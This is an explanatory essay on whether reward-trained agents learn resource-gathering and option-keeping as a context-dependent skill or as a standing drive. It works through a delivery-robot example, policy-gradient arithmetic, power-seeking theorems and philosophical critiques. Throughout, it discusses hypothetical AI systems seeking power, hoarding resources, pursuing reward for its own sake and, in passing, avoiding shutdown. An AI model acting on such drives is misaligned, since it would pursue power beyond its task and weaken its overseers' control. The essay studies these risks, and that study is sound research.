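# Resource-gathering and option-keeping in trained agents: conditional skill or standing drive?

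## Why might a useful habit become a drive, and what is the reply?

Money, tools, fuel, information and the freedom to change course later are useful to people with very different plans. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) traces the general idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2012 *instrumental convergence* thesis holds that certain subgoals are useful for reaching almost any final goal.

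AI safety researchers often discuss the thesis as a claim about plans, that a capable system with a long-term goal would work out that resources help and go and get them. But gathering could also take hold without any plan. Developers train many AI systems by reward on many tasks, and gathering supplies or keeping options open helps with most of them. After enough training, a system might gather out of habit, even when the task doesn't call for supplies. Or it might learn gathering as an ordinary skill and use it only on tasks that need it. There is a reasonable argument for each outcome, and both arguments start from the same facts about how learning by reward works.

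### Learning by reward

*Reinforcement learning* trains a program, the *agent*, by trial and error. The agent meets a situation, acts, and receives a number, the *reward*, that scores the result. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) quotes the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, which defines reinforcement learning as learning "how to map situations to actions so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". The map is the agent's *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. In current systems a neural network computes those probabilities, and training consists of many small changes to the network's weights.

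Take a delivery robot that works from a depot. Beside the door stands a shelf of charged spare batteries, and at the start of each errand the robot either drives straight off or first stops for a spare. It receives 10 points for a delivered parcel and nothing for a failed delivery, and the time it spends on the stop costs it 1 point. On a long errand the robot's own battery runs flat half the time, but with a spare on board the robot always arrives. On a short errand it always arrives anyway. The numbers are invented, but they give the average rewards that the argument needs:

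| | Long errand | Short errand |
|---|---|---|
| Drives straight off | 5 | 10 |
| Stops for a spare battery first | 9 | 9 |

"Stop for a spare first" is a *heuristic*, a rule of behaviour that usually helps. A *context* is a kind of situation the agent meets in training, as far as the agent can perceive it. An *exception* is a context in which following the heuristic lowers reward, which for this robot means short errands.

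The *advantage* of an action is how much better it does than the policy's average in the same situation. It is written A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the expected reward after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the expected reward from following the current policy in s. Suppose the robot starts out stopping on half of its long errands and half of its short ones. On long errands it averages 7 points, so stopping has an advantage of +2 and driving straight off has an advantage of −2. On short errands it averages 9.5, so stopping has an advantage of −0.5 and driving straight off has an advantage of +0.5.

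*Credit assignment* is the part of learning that determines which actions and computations to strengthen or weaken after a reward. In policy-gradient methods, the family that Turner's essay deals with, actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative advantage less so. Turner gives the example of a person eating pizza with friends. The taste of the first bite triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as that the shop is nearby, or that one should take a bite when the slice is close and one's mouth is empty. Many of these thoughts are conditional, and they become more likely in *similar situations* rather than in all situations. In November 2022, Turner corrected the essay on a closely related point, replacing the claim that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it with the claim that reward makes certain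 kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. Much of the disagreement about drives is over how wide a range of situations counts as similar.

### The argument for a drive

Ngo and colleagues use the rule of thumb that, other things equal, a policy is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal correlates with reward. They describe three ways this might lead to unwanted goals. Developers may reward the wrong thing on task after task, the agent may fix on the machinery that delivers the reward, or features of the environment may correlate with reward by accident, even where developers reward exactly what they intend. Resource-gathering is an example of the third. Many real-world tasks require resources, so training could consistently reinforce the goal of acquiring them.

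The robot's developers reward it for delivering parcels, never for carrying batteries. But if most errands are long, a robot that stops for a spare battery will have one on board most of the times it earns its 10 points. Having a spare then predicts reward nearly as well as delivering the parcel does, and a network that came to treat spare batteries as worth having in themselves would score well.

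Ngo and colleagues accept that training on a wider range of tasks would remove many accidental correlations. If every customer in training had a red door, the robot might learn to head for red doors, and adding customers with blue doors would correct this. Variety does much less to remove resource-gathering, because supplies are more likely than not to help in a new kind of task, so some of the added tasks would reinforce the habit while others discouraged it. Ngo and colleagues compare this to human evolution, which left people with goals, such as social approval, that were correlated with genetic fitness in the ancestral environment.

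The same paper also gives an argument from simplicity. Neural networks and their training methods tend to favour simple solutions, and a goal with fewer restrictions may be simpler to represent. "Follow instructions", for example, is simpler than "follow instructions in English". OpenAI trained the language model InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, but it also followed them in French, which suggests to Ngo and colleagues that it had learned something broader than its training required. They also expect some goals learned from accidental correlations to be likely because they are simple explanations of the reward data. On this view, simplicity favours "fetch a spare" over "fetch a spare unless the errand is short".

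The size of the head start is hard to estimate because it depends on what else the network computes. If a robot already estimates the length of its route in order to steer, a condition on that length adds very little. If nothing else in the robot's work requires it to represent distance, the condition adds much more, and the simplicity argument is stronger.

Kokotajlo (2025) describes how a resource-gathering drive might form in *AI Goals Forecast*, a companion to *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. The forecast considers which goals a hypothetical system called Agent-3 would have after training on video games, coding and mathematics problems, computer-use tasks and logs of real AI research. Under Kokotajlo's fifth hypothesis, Agent-3 acquires goals that correlated with reward during training but no longer maximise it in new settings. Goals that are useful almost everywhere are a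 special case. Accumulating resources is often useful, so the system might develop a drive to do it. It might also develop a drive like curiosity, because learning important things is often useful, and something like boredom, because highly repetitive situations are often traps. He means these as terminal goals, which the system pursues for their own sake.

Kokotajlo also sees two weak points in this argument. Goals of this sort are rather specific compared with all the other proxies that training might instil. The goals that developers intend are also decent proxies for reward, so one has to explain why training would instil a goal like acquiring batteries instead.

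In a later post, *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*, Turner sets out a version of the argument in six premises. The first five are that people will configure AI systems to complete tasks autonomously and reliably; that this process reinforces and generalises whatever behaviour completes tasks reliably; that many tasks involve seeking power; that the AI will complete these tasks by seeking power; and that training will therefore repeatedly reinforce it for seeking power. The sixth is that there is "a decent chance" that the reinforced circuits prioritise power for the AI's own sake. The first five are fairly easy to grant, at least for systems that do long, open-ended work. The argument depends mainly on the sixth, the claim that reinforcement on tasks where power helps produces something that generalises beyond those tasks.

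*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proves that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. The theorem supports the premise that gathering resources and keeping options open usually help, but it can't support the step from there to a drive, because an optimal policy, by definition, never stops for a battery in a context where stopping lowers expected reward.

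### The reply

All of this concentrates on the errands where the battery helps. The robot runs short errands too, and training scores those by the same rule. In steps:

1. The robot stops for a battery on a long errand and earns more than its average on such errands. Credit assignment makes stopping more probable in situations like that one.
2. The robot stops on a short errand and earns less than its average on such errands. Credit assignment makes stopping less probable in situations like that one.
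3. The delivery slip shows the distance. Long and short errands therefore produce different inputs to the network, and its weights can encode a high probability of stopping for one and a low probability for the other.
4. Any leftover tendency to stop on short errands costs a point each time it shows. The correction goes on for as long as the tendency and the training both last.
5. The robot ends up stopping before long errands and driving straight off on short ones. The rule that survives is "gather when it pays".

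The process that built the habit also trims it, even if nobody notices the waste and the robot never reflects on its habits.

If the reply is right, "consistently reinforced" poorly describes resource-gathering, because training reinforces it where it helps and penalises it where it doesn't. Ngo and colleagues' rule of thumb can even be used to support the reply. Suppose four errands in five are long. A robot that always stops averages 9 points, while one that stops only before long errands averages 9.2. "Gather when it helps" correlates with reward better than plain "gather" does, so by that rule of thumb an agent is more likely to learn it, unless the simplicity of plain "gather" outweighs the difference.

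Step 3 matters more than it may seem to. If the slip didn't give the distance and the robot had no other clue to it, the robot would face only one kind of situation. Stopping would earn 9 points on average, and driving straight off would earn 6 (four errands in five at 5 points, one in five at 10). Training would teach the robot to stop every time, because no policy open to it does better. Its wasted stops before short errands would come from not knowing the distance. The reply doesn't apply to these errands, because an exception that the agent can't perceive isn't an exception in the sense defined above.

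No one seems to have published this reply in full with resource-gathering as its subject, so the five steps are a reconstruction. Ngo and colleagues touch on narrow exceptions in an endnote. The nearest full statement concerns a different goal. It is in Kokotajlo's fourth hypothesis, that Agent-3 ends up trying to get reward as such. The main argument for this hypothesis is that if Agent-3 is trying to do anything else, it will score lower in some training circumstances than a system obsessed with reward would, and training will then modify it towards that obsession. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made a similar case in the comments under Turner's 2022 essay, arguing that a policy of choosing the actions one expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform a policy of trying to complete the task, so gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts the weights) will usually select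 the first policy over time. Lukas Finnveden added that an agent is less likely to learn a goal other than reward if there are always small gaps between reward and that goal.

These arguments share steps 2 and 4 with the reply about batteries, but they claim considerably more than the reply needs. The reply requires only that the robot's battery rule acquire a condition, not that the robot care about reward or even represent it. Turner rejects the view that trained agents will mainly pursue reward, but he accepts that they can learn conditions. Among the new thoughts that reward can create, the 2022 essay lists the thought that one shouldn't buy pizza when one is mostly full. So a reader can side with Turner against Christiano on reward-seeking and still accept the reply.

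Kokotajlo gives several replies to the argument for reward-seeking that also apply to batteries. Situations where the other goal reduces reward may never arise in training, because some proxies match reward perfectly there. For example, every errand in the robot's training might be long. Or such situations may be so rare that the long-run trend makes no practical difference within a finite number of training steps. The robot's *regret*, meaning the shortfall of its expected reward from the best achievable in the same environment, shows how weak the pressure can get. If one errand in a hundred is short, a robot that always stops has a regret of 0.01 points per errand, on an average of about 9. Step 4 still holds for that robot, but its effect may be too slow to matter before training ends.

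He also points out that reward constrains a system's behavior only in the situations it meets in training. In unfamiliar situations, what the network was already inclined to learn determines how it behaves. For the robot, an unfamiliar situation could be a type of errand that never appeared on any slip.

A further difficulty for the reply comes from Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They describe training as a process in which "cognitive patterns", computations that affect what the system does, gain or lose influence according to the behaviour they produce. The reply is compatible with this account, which allows for motivations that operate only in some contexts. But they also argue that training strengthens widely applicable heuristics more, overall, than narrow ones. They draw a comparison with language models, where training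 on a particular text teaches a model that text's words and also general patterns that help to predict it. The general patterns gain more in total because they recur across texts. Similarly, "stop for a battery" applies on every long errand, while the exception "but not before trips to the house next door" applies only on those trips.

Still, it's not obvious which side this favours. A robot could learn its exceptions one address at a time, in which case each would be narrow and slow to form. Or it could learn to compare the length of the errand with the charge in its battery, which gives the right answer for every errand, long or short. That comparison is the more general heuristic, so by Mallen and Shlegeris's argument it should beat a bare habit of stopping, provided the network finds it. I doubt that argument alone can settle whether the network does, so we would need experiments to find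 out.

### Telling a skill from a drive

A *conditional skill* is an ability that an agent uses only when it serves the current goal. A *standing drive* is a tendency to do something in every context, even when that lowers the agent's reward. Before a short errand, a robot with the skill leaves immediately and earns 10 points, while a robot with the drive stops first and earns 9.

Before a long errand, both robots stop and both earn 9, so training on long errands alone gives no reward-based reason to produce one rather than the other. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to Mallen and Shlegeris's post, argues more generally that the AI motivations that fit training best all lead to the same behaviour in training. So if a system gathers a great deal on tasks where gathering helps, that is no evidence of a drive.

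The writer Gwern Branwen raised a version of this difficulty in a comment on TurnTrout's post. He saw no difference between an "intrinsic" drive for power and the ordinary instrumental kind. He argued that an agent facing unpredictable tasks ought to keep some savings or buy a little extra computing power, even if it can't say what for. Like insurance, the precaution usually won't help, but sometimes it will. He is right that a single unused battery shows nothing. Whether a context is an exception depends on the reward the agent could expect there when it chose, not on how one errand turned out.

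Turner's answer, as another commenter paraphrased it, was that the circuits in question seek power for its own sake, not because some broader plan requires it. Watching the system on tasks where power helps won't confirm or refute this claim about the inside of the network. A third participant in the thread made a more testable suggestion: power-seeking succeeds so often that the AI might lean towards too much of it even on a problem where the best strategy involves none. That tendency would be a standing drive as defined here, and one can look for it without first deciding what the system "really" wants.

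### Mixtures

A trained system may well fall somewhere between the two. Kokotajlo describes two ways a system can combine goals, and both apply to the robot.

In a *weighted compromise*, the system cares about both goals and trades one off against the other, like a person who gives a tenth of their income to charity. Suppose the robot's policy treats a spare battery as worth an extra half point, whatever the errand. Before a short errand, the robot still drives straight off, because stopping for the battery loses a full point. If the shelf were closer to the door, so that stopping lost only 0.3 points, the robot would stop every time. The extra value makes it accept small losses on any errand, but not large ones.

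In an *if-else compromise*, the system pursues one goal if some condition holds and another goal otherwise, with no trade-off between them. Kokotajlo's example is a company that maximises profit unless a visible disaster strikes nearby, in which case it turns to relief work. If the company were weighing the two goals against each other, it would give part of its profits to disaster relief around the world, or at least draw up an emergency plan. A robot with this kind of compromise might always stop for a battery when it leaves the main depot and never when it leaves the branch depot. It loses nothing on short errands from the branch depot, but on short errands from the main depot it still stops, however much it loses by stopping.

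A conditional skill has the same form as an if-else compromise whose condition picks out exactly the contexts where gathering is useful. If the condition is slightly off, the robot behaves sensibly on most errands and has something like a drive on the rest. An experimenter could tell a weighing robot from an if-else robot by increasing the penalty for making the stop before short errands. The weighing robot skips the stop once the penalty is large enough, while the if-else robot keeps making it wherever its condition holds.

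Kokotajlo and two colleagues, listed in his table as Thomas and Eli, estimated how likely each possibility is to feature prominently in a true account of what drives Agent-3's behaviour. Several can feature prominently at once, so their estimates needn't add up to 100%.

| | Kokotajlo | Thomas | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxies and convergent goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| If-else compromises | 80% | 90% | 80% |
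| Weighted compromises | 40% | 90% | 80% |

The three forecasters call themselves extremely uncertain, and they are guessing about an imaginary system. The table gives no separate probability for a drive to gather resources, because the top row combines that drive with every other proxy, even making score counters go up, and the compromise rows cover mixtures of any goals in the forecast. All three do expect goals that switch on and off with the context, and Kokotajlo thinks these are twice as likely as goals that the system weighs against each other in every context.

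## When does gathering resources or keeping options open cost reward?

The reply about short errands works only if exceptions exist, but there is a simple argument that they shouldn't. An agent can always ignore an extra option, so its best available result can't be worse than before. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes this precise. He treats a decision as a tree of later choices and chance events, and asks which *lotteries* (probability distributions over final outcomes) the agent could bring about from each branch. If one branch offers every lottery the other does, plus others, an agent that maximises expected utility never does worse by taking it. Free information is an example, since the agent can collect it and then act as it would have anyway.

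The argument depends on the agent giving up nothing for the option, and Tarsney accepts that most choices, if not all, involve trade-offs. The delivery robot, for example, cannot both stop at the shelf for a spare and deliver at the earliest possible time, so the errand determines which choice is better. Exceptions therefore arise where the agent gives up something of value to gather resources or to wait.

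### What the agent gives up

When gathering resources or keeping options open reduces reward, the reason is often lost time. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stockpiling resources or developing advanced technology would be irrational for it, because the person would wait longer for the milk. Reinforcement learning usually penalizes delay through a *discount factor*, a number γ between 0 and 1, by multiplying a reward received k steps later by γᵏ. If an agent is instead rewarded for delivering a parcel by a deadline, stopping along the way doesn't reduce the reward unless it makes the parcel late, in which case the agent loses the whole reward.

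Gathering resources also takes effort and can fail. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time more than the money and might not succeed. A longer menu of options takes longer to choose from, and it may cause resentment among people with shorter ones. Fetching the spare leaves the robot with less charge if the shelf is so far away that the trip uses more than the spare holds.

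If one spare battery gets the robot through any errand, a second adds nothing. Having the second doesn't itself reduce reward, but fetching it is a mistake if it causes even a slight delay. The same is true of the first spare on an errand short enough to finish without it.

Developers can also penalize gathering directly by subtracting points for each battery taken, much as they sometimes penalize language models for tool calls. If the penalty were too large, taking a battery would lower the agent's reward even on long errands.

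Finally, an agent can sometimes earn more by committing itself than by staying flexible. A customer might pay extra for a guaranteed delivery slot, which the robot can only offer by giving up the freedom to run another errand first. In an example from Gallow, even free information does harm. An agent wants only paperclips. Yesterday some predictors, who are never wrong, studied its program and awarded it 100 paperclips if they foresaw that it would hand one back today. They will tell it what they predicted unless it first pays 90 paperclips. Once it knows the prediction, it has no reason to hand one back, so they will have foreseen that it wouldn't, and it gets nothing. If it doesn't know, and it treats its own choice as evidence of what they predicted, it hands one back and ends up with 9, so it pays to stay ignorant. If it could bind itself in advance to hand one back, it would end up with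 99. Tarsney's result doesn't cover this case, because his trees give every chance event a fixed probability, while here the award depends on how the agent is going to choose.

### The robot's break-even point

Suppose the stop's only drawback is a 3-step delay. With a discount factor of 0.95, stopping multiplies the value of the errand by 0.95³, or 0.857. Let a delivered parcel be worth 1 if the robot leaves at once. As before, the robot fails half its long errands without a spare and never fails a short one.

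| | Long errand | Short errand |
|---|---|---|
| Drives straight off | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Stops for a spare battery first | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| Effect of stopping | +0.357 | −0.143 |

The stop increases the robot's expected reward whenever γᵏ is greater than its chance of success without the spare. At this discount factor, the robot would gain by stopping before a long errand if the stop took 13 steps, but not if it took 14. Before a short errand, any delay reduces its expected reward.

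Now suppose the robot can't tell the errands apart, and a share p of them are short. Driving straight off earns 0.5 + 0.5p on average and stopping earns 0.857, so they earn the same when p is about 0.71. The robot should always stop unless more than about 71% of errands are short.

The break-even point depends heavily on the discount factor. At 0.99, the robot should always stop unless about 94% or more of errands are short, while at 0.8 it should stop only if fewer than about 2% are short.

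A robot that can read the distance earns more than one that always stops or never stops, and the reward for learning this skill is greatest when those two habits earn about the same. If 20% of errands are short, it earns only about 0.03 more per errand than a robot that always stops. The difference rises to about 0.10 at the break-even point, then shrinks as short errands become more common, because never stopping is then right on most errands.

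### What the power-seeking theorems prove

AI safety researchers usually cite *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* for a more general claim about how often keeping options open leads to more reward. Turner and his co-authors work with finite *Markov decision processes*, which are environments with fixed lists of states and actions, and fixed probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. They hold the environment constant and vary the reward function, which assigns a number to each state. A state's *power* is roughly the reward an optimal agent could collect from there on, averaged over a range of reward functions.

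The word "most" in "most reward functions" has a technical meaning. One takes a reward function, swaps its numbers among the states in every possible way, and counts how many of the resulting functions favour each action. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the count with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Three different values, say 10, 5 and 0, can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways:

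| Value of death | Value of cherry | Value of apple | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Going right is best in four cases out of six because there are more outcomes on that side. The general proofs rely on the same symmetry. If the options on the right contain a copy of the options on the left, then every reward function that favours left has a swapped version that favours right, so at least as many reward functions favour right as favour left. Turner and Tadepalli show that if there are n suitable swaps for each function that favours left, at least n times as many functions favour right.

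This count gives every permutation the same weight, but Turner and his co-authors acknowledge that developers are more likely to specify some permutations than others in practice. The theorem therefore doesn't give the share of training tasks on which stopping earns more reward, so it can't be used to complete the robot's break-even calculation.

How widely the results apply depends heavily on the discount factor, γ. When γ is 0, only the next state's reward counts, so if the rewards of all states are independent draws from the same distribution, an action gains no advantage from leaving more options open later. One proposition holds for every value of γ, but it requires symmetries that are, by the paper's own account, hard to satisfy. The theorem that applies to many ordinary environments covers the case where γ is 1 and the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. That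 average depends only on the cycle of states the agent ends up in, so a delay in getting there doesn't reduce it.

The more widely applicable theorem thus doesn't count the reward lost to a one-off delay, but repeated delays lower the average because they become part of the cycle. If the robot delivers a parcel every six steps, adding a three-step stop to each errand cuts its average to one parcel every nine. The theorem also compares groups of cycles that don't overlap, and Turner and his co-authors expect choices between such groups mainly where actions are irreversible, as when Pac-Man dies. A robot that returns to its depot after every errand doesn't face such a choice, because it can still fetch a battery later, whatever it does now.

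An appendix to the 2021 paper describes an environment in which seeking power is suboptimal for most reward functions. One action leads to a state from which the agent can reach three final states, and the other leads to a state from which it can reach only two of them. With rewards drawn at random, the first state has more power (3/4 against 2/3). But the second action is optimal for the two thirds of reward functions whose best final state is one of those two, because it gets there more directly.

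The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources when γ is close to 1. Its proofs concern keeping options open and, as a special case, avoiding being shut down.

### From most goals to one trained agent

A claim about most goals allows exceptions. In the Pac-Man table, dying is the best choice for two of the six goals, even though it closes off options. Turner and Tadepalli give another example from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. If the agent receives 1 point for being in the initial state and 0 everywhere else, the optimal policy is to stay put and forgo every other room and treasure. They expect any reasonable learning procedure to find this policy.

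The 2021 paper proves its theorems for optimal policies and cautions that learned policies are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli require *retargetability* instead of optimality. A decision procedure is retargetable if, whenever some setting of its parameters makes it choose from the smaller of two sets of outcomes, rearranging that setting can make it choose from the larger. Many procedures are retargetable, including some that learn by trial and error, but a procedure that always does the same thing is not. DQN, a well-known learning algorithm from 2015, isn't retargetable in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge because it explores too poorly to leave the room under any reward function. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will be more retargetable and will therefore more often produce agents that seek power.

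But retargetability concerns changes to the reward between training runs, while the argument for a drive concerns one agent trained on many tasks. Suppose that stopping for a battery is optimal on 90 tasks out of 100. If developers trained a separate robot to optimality on each task, 90 robots would stop and 10 wouldn't, and none would have a habit that reduced its reward. If they trained one robot on all 100 tasks, it might or might not learn to treat the 10 exceptions differently, and neither theorem covers this case. Turner and Tadepalli note that a reward function need not describe the goals of the agent it trains. They suspect that different rewards would instil different internal goals, but label this as speculation.

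### The philosophical objections

Gallow objects to an earlier step in the argument. In his statement of instrumental convergence, Nick Bostrom infers that many agents are likely to pursue resources from the claim that resources would help with a wide range of goals. Gallow thinks this doesn't follow, because whether it's rational to pursue something also depends on the drawbacks, the risks and the alternatives. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the same two claims and adds that agents usually have several goals. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and the welfare of others.

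Gallow then asks what we can predict about an agent whose desires are drawn at random. He assumes that no outcome is favoured in advance, that the strength of the agent's desire for each outcome is as likely to be a given amount above the average as below it, and that knowing how much the agent wants one outcome gives no information about the others. In a one-off decision, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two options, even if only one of them brings resources.

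This result weakens the argument for a drive less than it might seem to. A robot with random desires is as likely to want the parcel lost as delivered, and a robot that wants it lost has no use for a spare battery. But developers reward completed tasks, and supplies help complete them, so the share of training tasks that favour gathering could be far above half, or far below if nearly all the tasks are short. Gallow assumes random desires only for the sake of argument, and says it's fair to doubt that a system trained for a task would have them.

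When more choices lie ahead, he does find a bias towards keeping options open. Suppose an agent is offered a different prize each day and the game ends when it takes one. If there are ten prizes and the agent's desires for them are random and independent, there is a 90% chance that its favourite comes later and it should let the first prize go. The other 10% of cases are the kind of exception the reply depends on, because an agent whose favourite comes first only loses by waiting.

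Gallow also shows that this bias can favor a dangerous option over a safe one. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Other things being equal, an agent with random desires is more likely to play, because playing can lead to further choices.

Tarsney defends a limited version of convergence. Gallow had objected that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then power is useful by definition, and so are birthday candles that one gives up nothing to get. Tarsney replies that the formal results also have implications for power that an agent must give something up to get. If moving to a new position would let an agent shift some probability from any outcome to any other, then any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will accept at least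 a small risk to make the move. General-purpose resources may come close to giving an agent this ability, though Tarsney calls that connection tenuous. The argument doesn't apply to the robot on a short errand, which already gets its best outcome with certainty and so has no probability left to shift.

He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and two kinds of control over them. With the first, the agent can rule out one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. With the second, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first kind, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 0.92. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it 0.25 rather than 0.11. Which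 position is more powerful therefore depends on the goal, and an agent that always chose the same kind of control would choose wrongly under one of these goals.

Tarsney thinks the main exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Most agents would find that tempting, and some would give up a lot for it. But he expects an agent to pass it up if its prospects are already very good or the downsides of seeking power are very large. In a world of many rivals, where pursuing power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life, he thinks convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents do.

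Some simple game-playing agents learned to collect keys even when that meant opening fewer chests. Thorstad doubts that a language model would do the same, because any current model can explain why it would be a mistake. He asked GPT-4o whether it would collect only keys, and it answered that hoarding them would be counterproductive when the game rewards opened chests. This is one answer from a model that is now old. It shows that the model can recognize when collecting keys is counterproductive if someone asks, but it's much weaker evidence about what the model would do after being rewarded, over thousands of games, for picking up keys on the way to chests.

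## How does training by reward learn an exception?

According to the reply to the argument for a drive, credit assignment makes an agent less likely to stop for a battery before short errands. That is true of each update on a short errand, but the overall effect also depends on how large those updates are and on how updates from long errands change behavior before short ones. Both depend on the learning rule and on which weights the network uses in each context.

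### The policy-gradient rule

A network usually gives each action a score, called its *logit*, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. With two actions, the probabilities depend only on u, the first action's logit minus the second's. The probability of the first action is σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), the *sigmoid* function, which equals 50% at u = 0, about 95% at u = 3 and 99.3% at u = 5.

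A policy-gradient method estimates how expected reward would change with each weight, and then moves each weight a small step in the direction that raises it. For the simplest case, a policy with a separate logit θ(s, a) for every action in every state, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the gradient as

∂V/∂θ(s, a) = d(s) · π(a|s) · A(s, a) / (1 − γ).

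Here d(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in state s (with later steps weighted less), π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a there, and A(s, a) is that action's advantage. The push on an action's logit is how often the situation comes up, times how often the agent takes the action in it, times how much better than average the action does. If each errand is a single decision, γ is 0 and the last factor in the formula disappears.

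At first, the delivery robot stopped on half its errands of each kind. Stopping had an advantage of +2 on long errands and −0.5 on short ones. The push on stopping is therefore 0.5 × 2 = 1 on long errands and 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25 on short ones, before we multiply by how common each kind is.

With two actions, the advantage of stopping equals (1 − π) times Δ, where π is the probability of stopping and Δ is how much more reward stopping earns than leaving. So the push is d(s) · π(1 − π) · Δ. The factor π(1 − π) is the slope of the sigmoid, σ'(u). It is 0.25 when the agent is undecided and about 0.0066 at u = 5, so an agent that nearly always does the same thing in some context learns very little there, even if what it does is wrong. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) proves more generally that as the probability of any one kind of outcome nears 1, the gradient shrinks at least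 in proportion to the remaining probability.

### A model with two weights

The next model is an invented illustration, not a published result. A share p of episodes are exceptions. In all other contexts gathering earns G more than not gathering, and in exceptions it earns L less. The agent gathers with probability σ(w) in common contexts and σ(w + v) in exceptions. The weight w acts everywhere, while v acts only when a cue, such as a short distance on the delivery slip, marks the exception. Apart from a constant, expected reward is

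J = (1 − p) · G · σ(w) − p · L · σ(w + v),

and its slopes are

dJ/dw = (1 − p) · G · σ'(w) − p · L · σ'(w + v)

dJ/dv = − p · L · σ'(w + v).

Both weights start at 0. One *unit step* changes each weight by its slope, so at a learning rate of 0.01, one unit step equals 100 updates. The calculations treat training as continuous and use the exact average update, so the results don't depend on which episodes happen to be sampled.

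Suppose first that there is no cue. Then v has no effect, both slopes of the sigmoid are the same, and w moves at a rate of ((1 − p)G − pL) · σ'(w). The agent ends up gathering everywhere if (1 − p)G − pL is positive and nowhere if it is negative. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) works through a case of this kind, in which an action earns 10 in one state and −100 in another, the two states are equally common, and a single weight sets the action's probability in both. The average is −45, so ordinary policy gradient abandons the action, even in the state where it helps. *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* (2026) gives a two-context example in which a shared weight instead enters with opposite signs, so any update that makes an action more likely in one context makes it less likely in the other.

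If the exceptions have their own weight u, which only they update, it changes at a rate of −pL · σ'(u). The time to go from a logit of 0 to −u is (2 sinh u + 2u)/(pL). Reaching a logit of −3, where the agent still gathers in about 5% of exceptions, takes 26/(pL) unit steps. If G = L = 1 and exceptions are 1% of episodes, that is about 2,600 steps, while common contexts reach a logit of +3 in about 26.

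This is slow, but only in proportion to how rare the exceptions are. Mei and colleagues prove an upper bound for separate logits that, for one-step tasks, also grows in proportion to 1 over the frequency of the rarest starting state. They also show that the shortfall in reward shrinks as 1/t, where t is the number of steps, and that plain softmax policy gradient can't make it shrink faster. In the model, the agent's remaining tendency to gather in exceptions eventually shrinks as 1/(pLt), so a faint tendency lasts a long time.

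In the third case, the agent has both the cue and the shared weight. At the start, with p = 1% and G = L = 1, the shared weight w rises at (0.99 − 0.01) × 0.25 = 0.245 per step, 98 times as fast as the correction v falls (0.0025 per step). Since w also acts in exceptions, the agent first learns to gather there too. After about 160 unit steps, w has reached 5 and v only −0.05, so the agent gathers in more than 99% of exceptions, even though it can see the cue and gathering there has lowered its reward every time. With separate weights, it would gather in about 40% of exceptions after the same number of steps.

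The slope for v is negative at every point, so v keeps falling as long as training lasts, and in the limit the agent learns the exception perfectly. The reply is right about where training is heading, but whether training gets there depends on how fast v falls.

### The exploration problem

At w = 5, with v still near 0, the agent skips gathering in about 1 of every 150 exceptions. If exceptions are 1% of episodes, that is 1 episode in 15,000. Those episodes are nearly the only evidence that leaving straight away would have earned more reward. An update compares the reward for what the agent did with its average reward in the same context. If the agent always gathers there, the two are equal, so the robot can lose a point on every short errand without any pressure to change.

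This problem stays mild with separate weights, because the exception's logit moves in the right direction from the first step and the agent tries leaving more and more often. With a shared weight, success in common contexts reduces the exploration the agent needs to learn the exception.

To study how models learn an exception from reward, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models from scratch on 9 million written-out puzzle games. In these games, for instance, a key usually opens a chest but jams 20% of the time. In a small share of games, the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, works. If the lock has changed in 5% of games, the hammer is the better choice after two failures with the key. They then trained the models by reward using GRPO, which makes a group of attempts at the same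 problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, the models learn nothing from that group.

When the original games had shown the switch to the hammer often enough, reward training produced something close to a conditional skill. The models' preference for the hammer fell from 22% to 10% after one failure and rose from 56% to 77% after two, and both changes favoured the better choice. When the switch was very rare in the original games, the same training cut the hammer's already small probability by between a quarter and a half, because attempts with the key kept winning and the models hardly ever tried the hammer.

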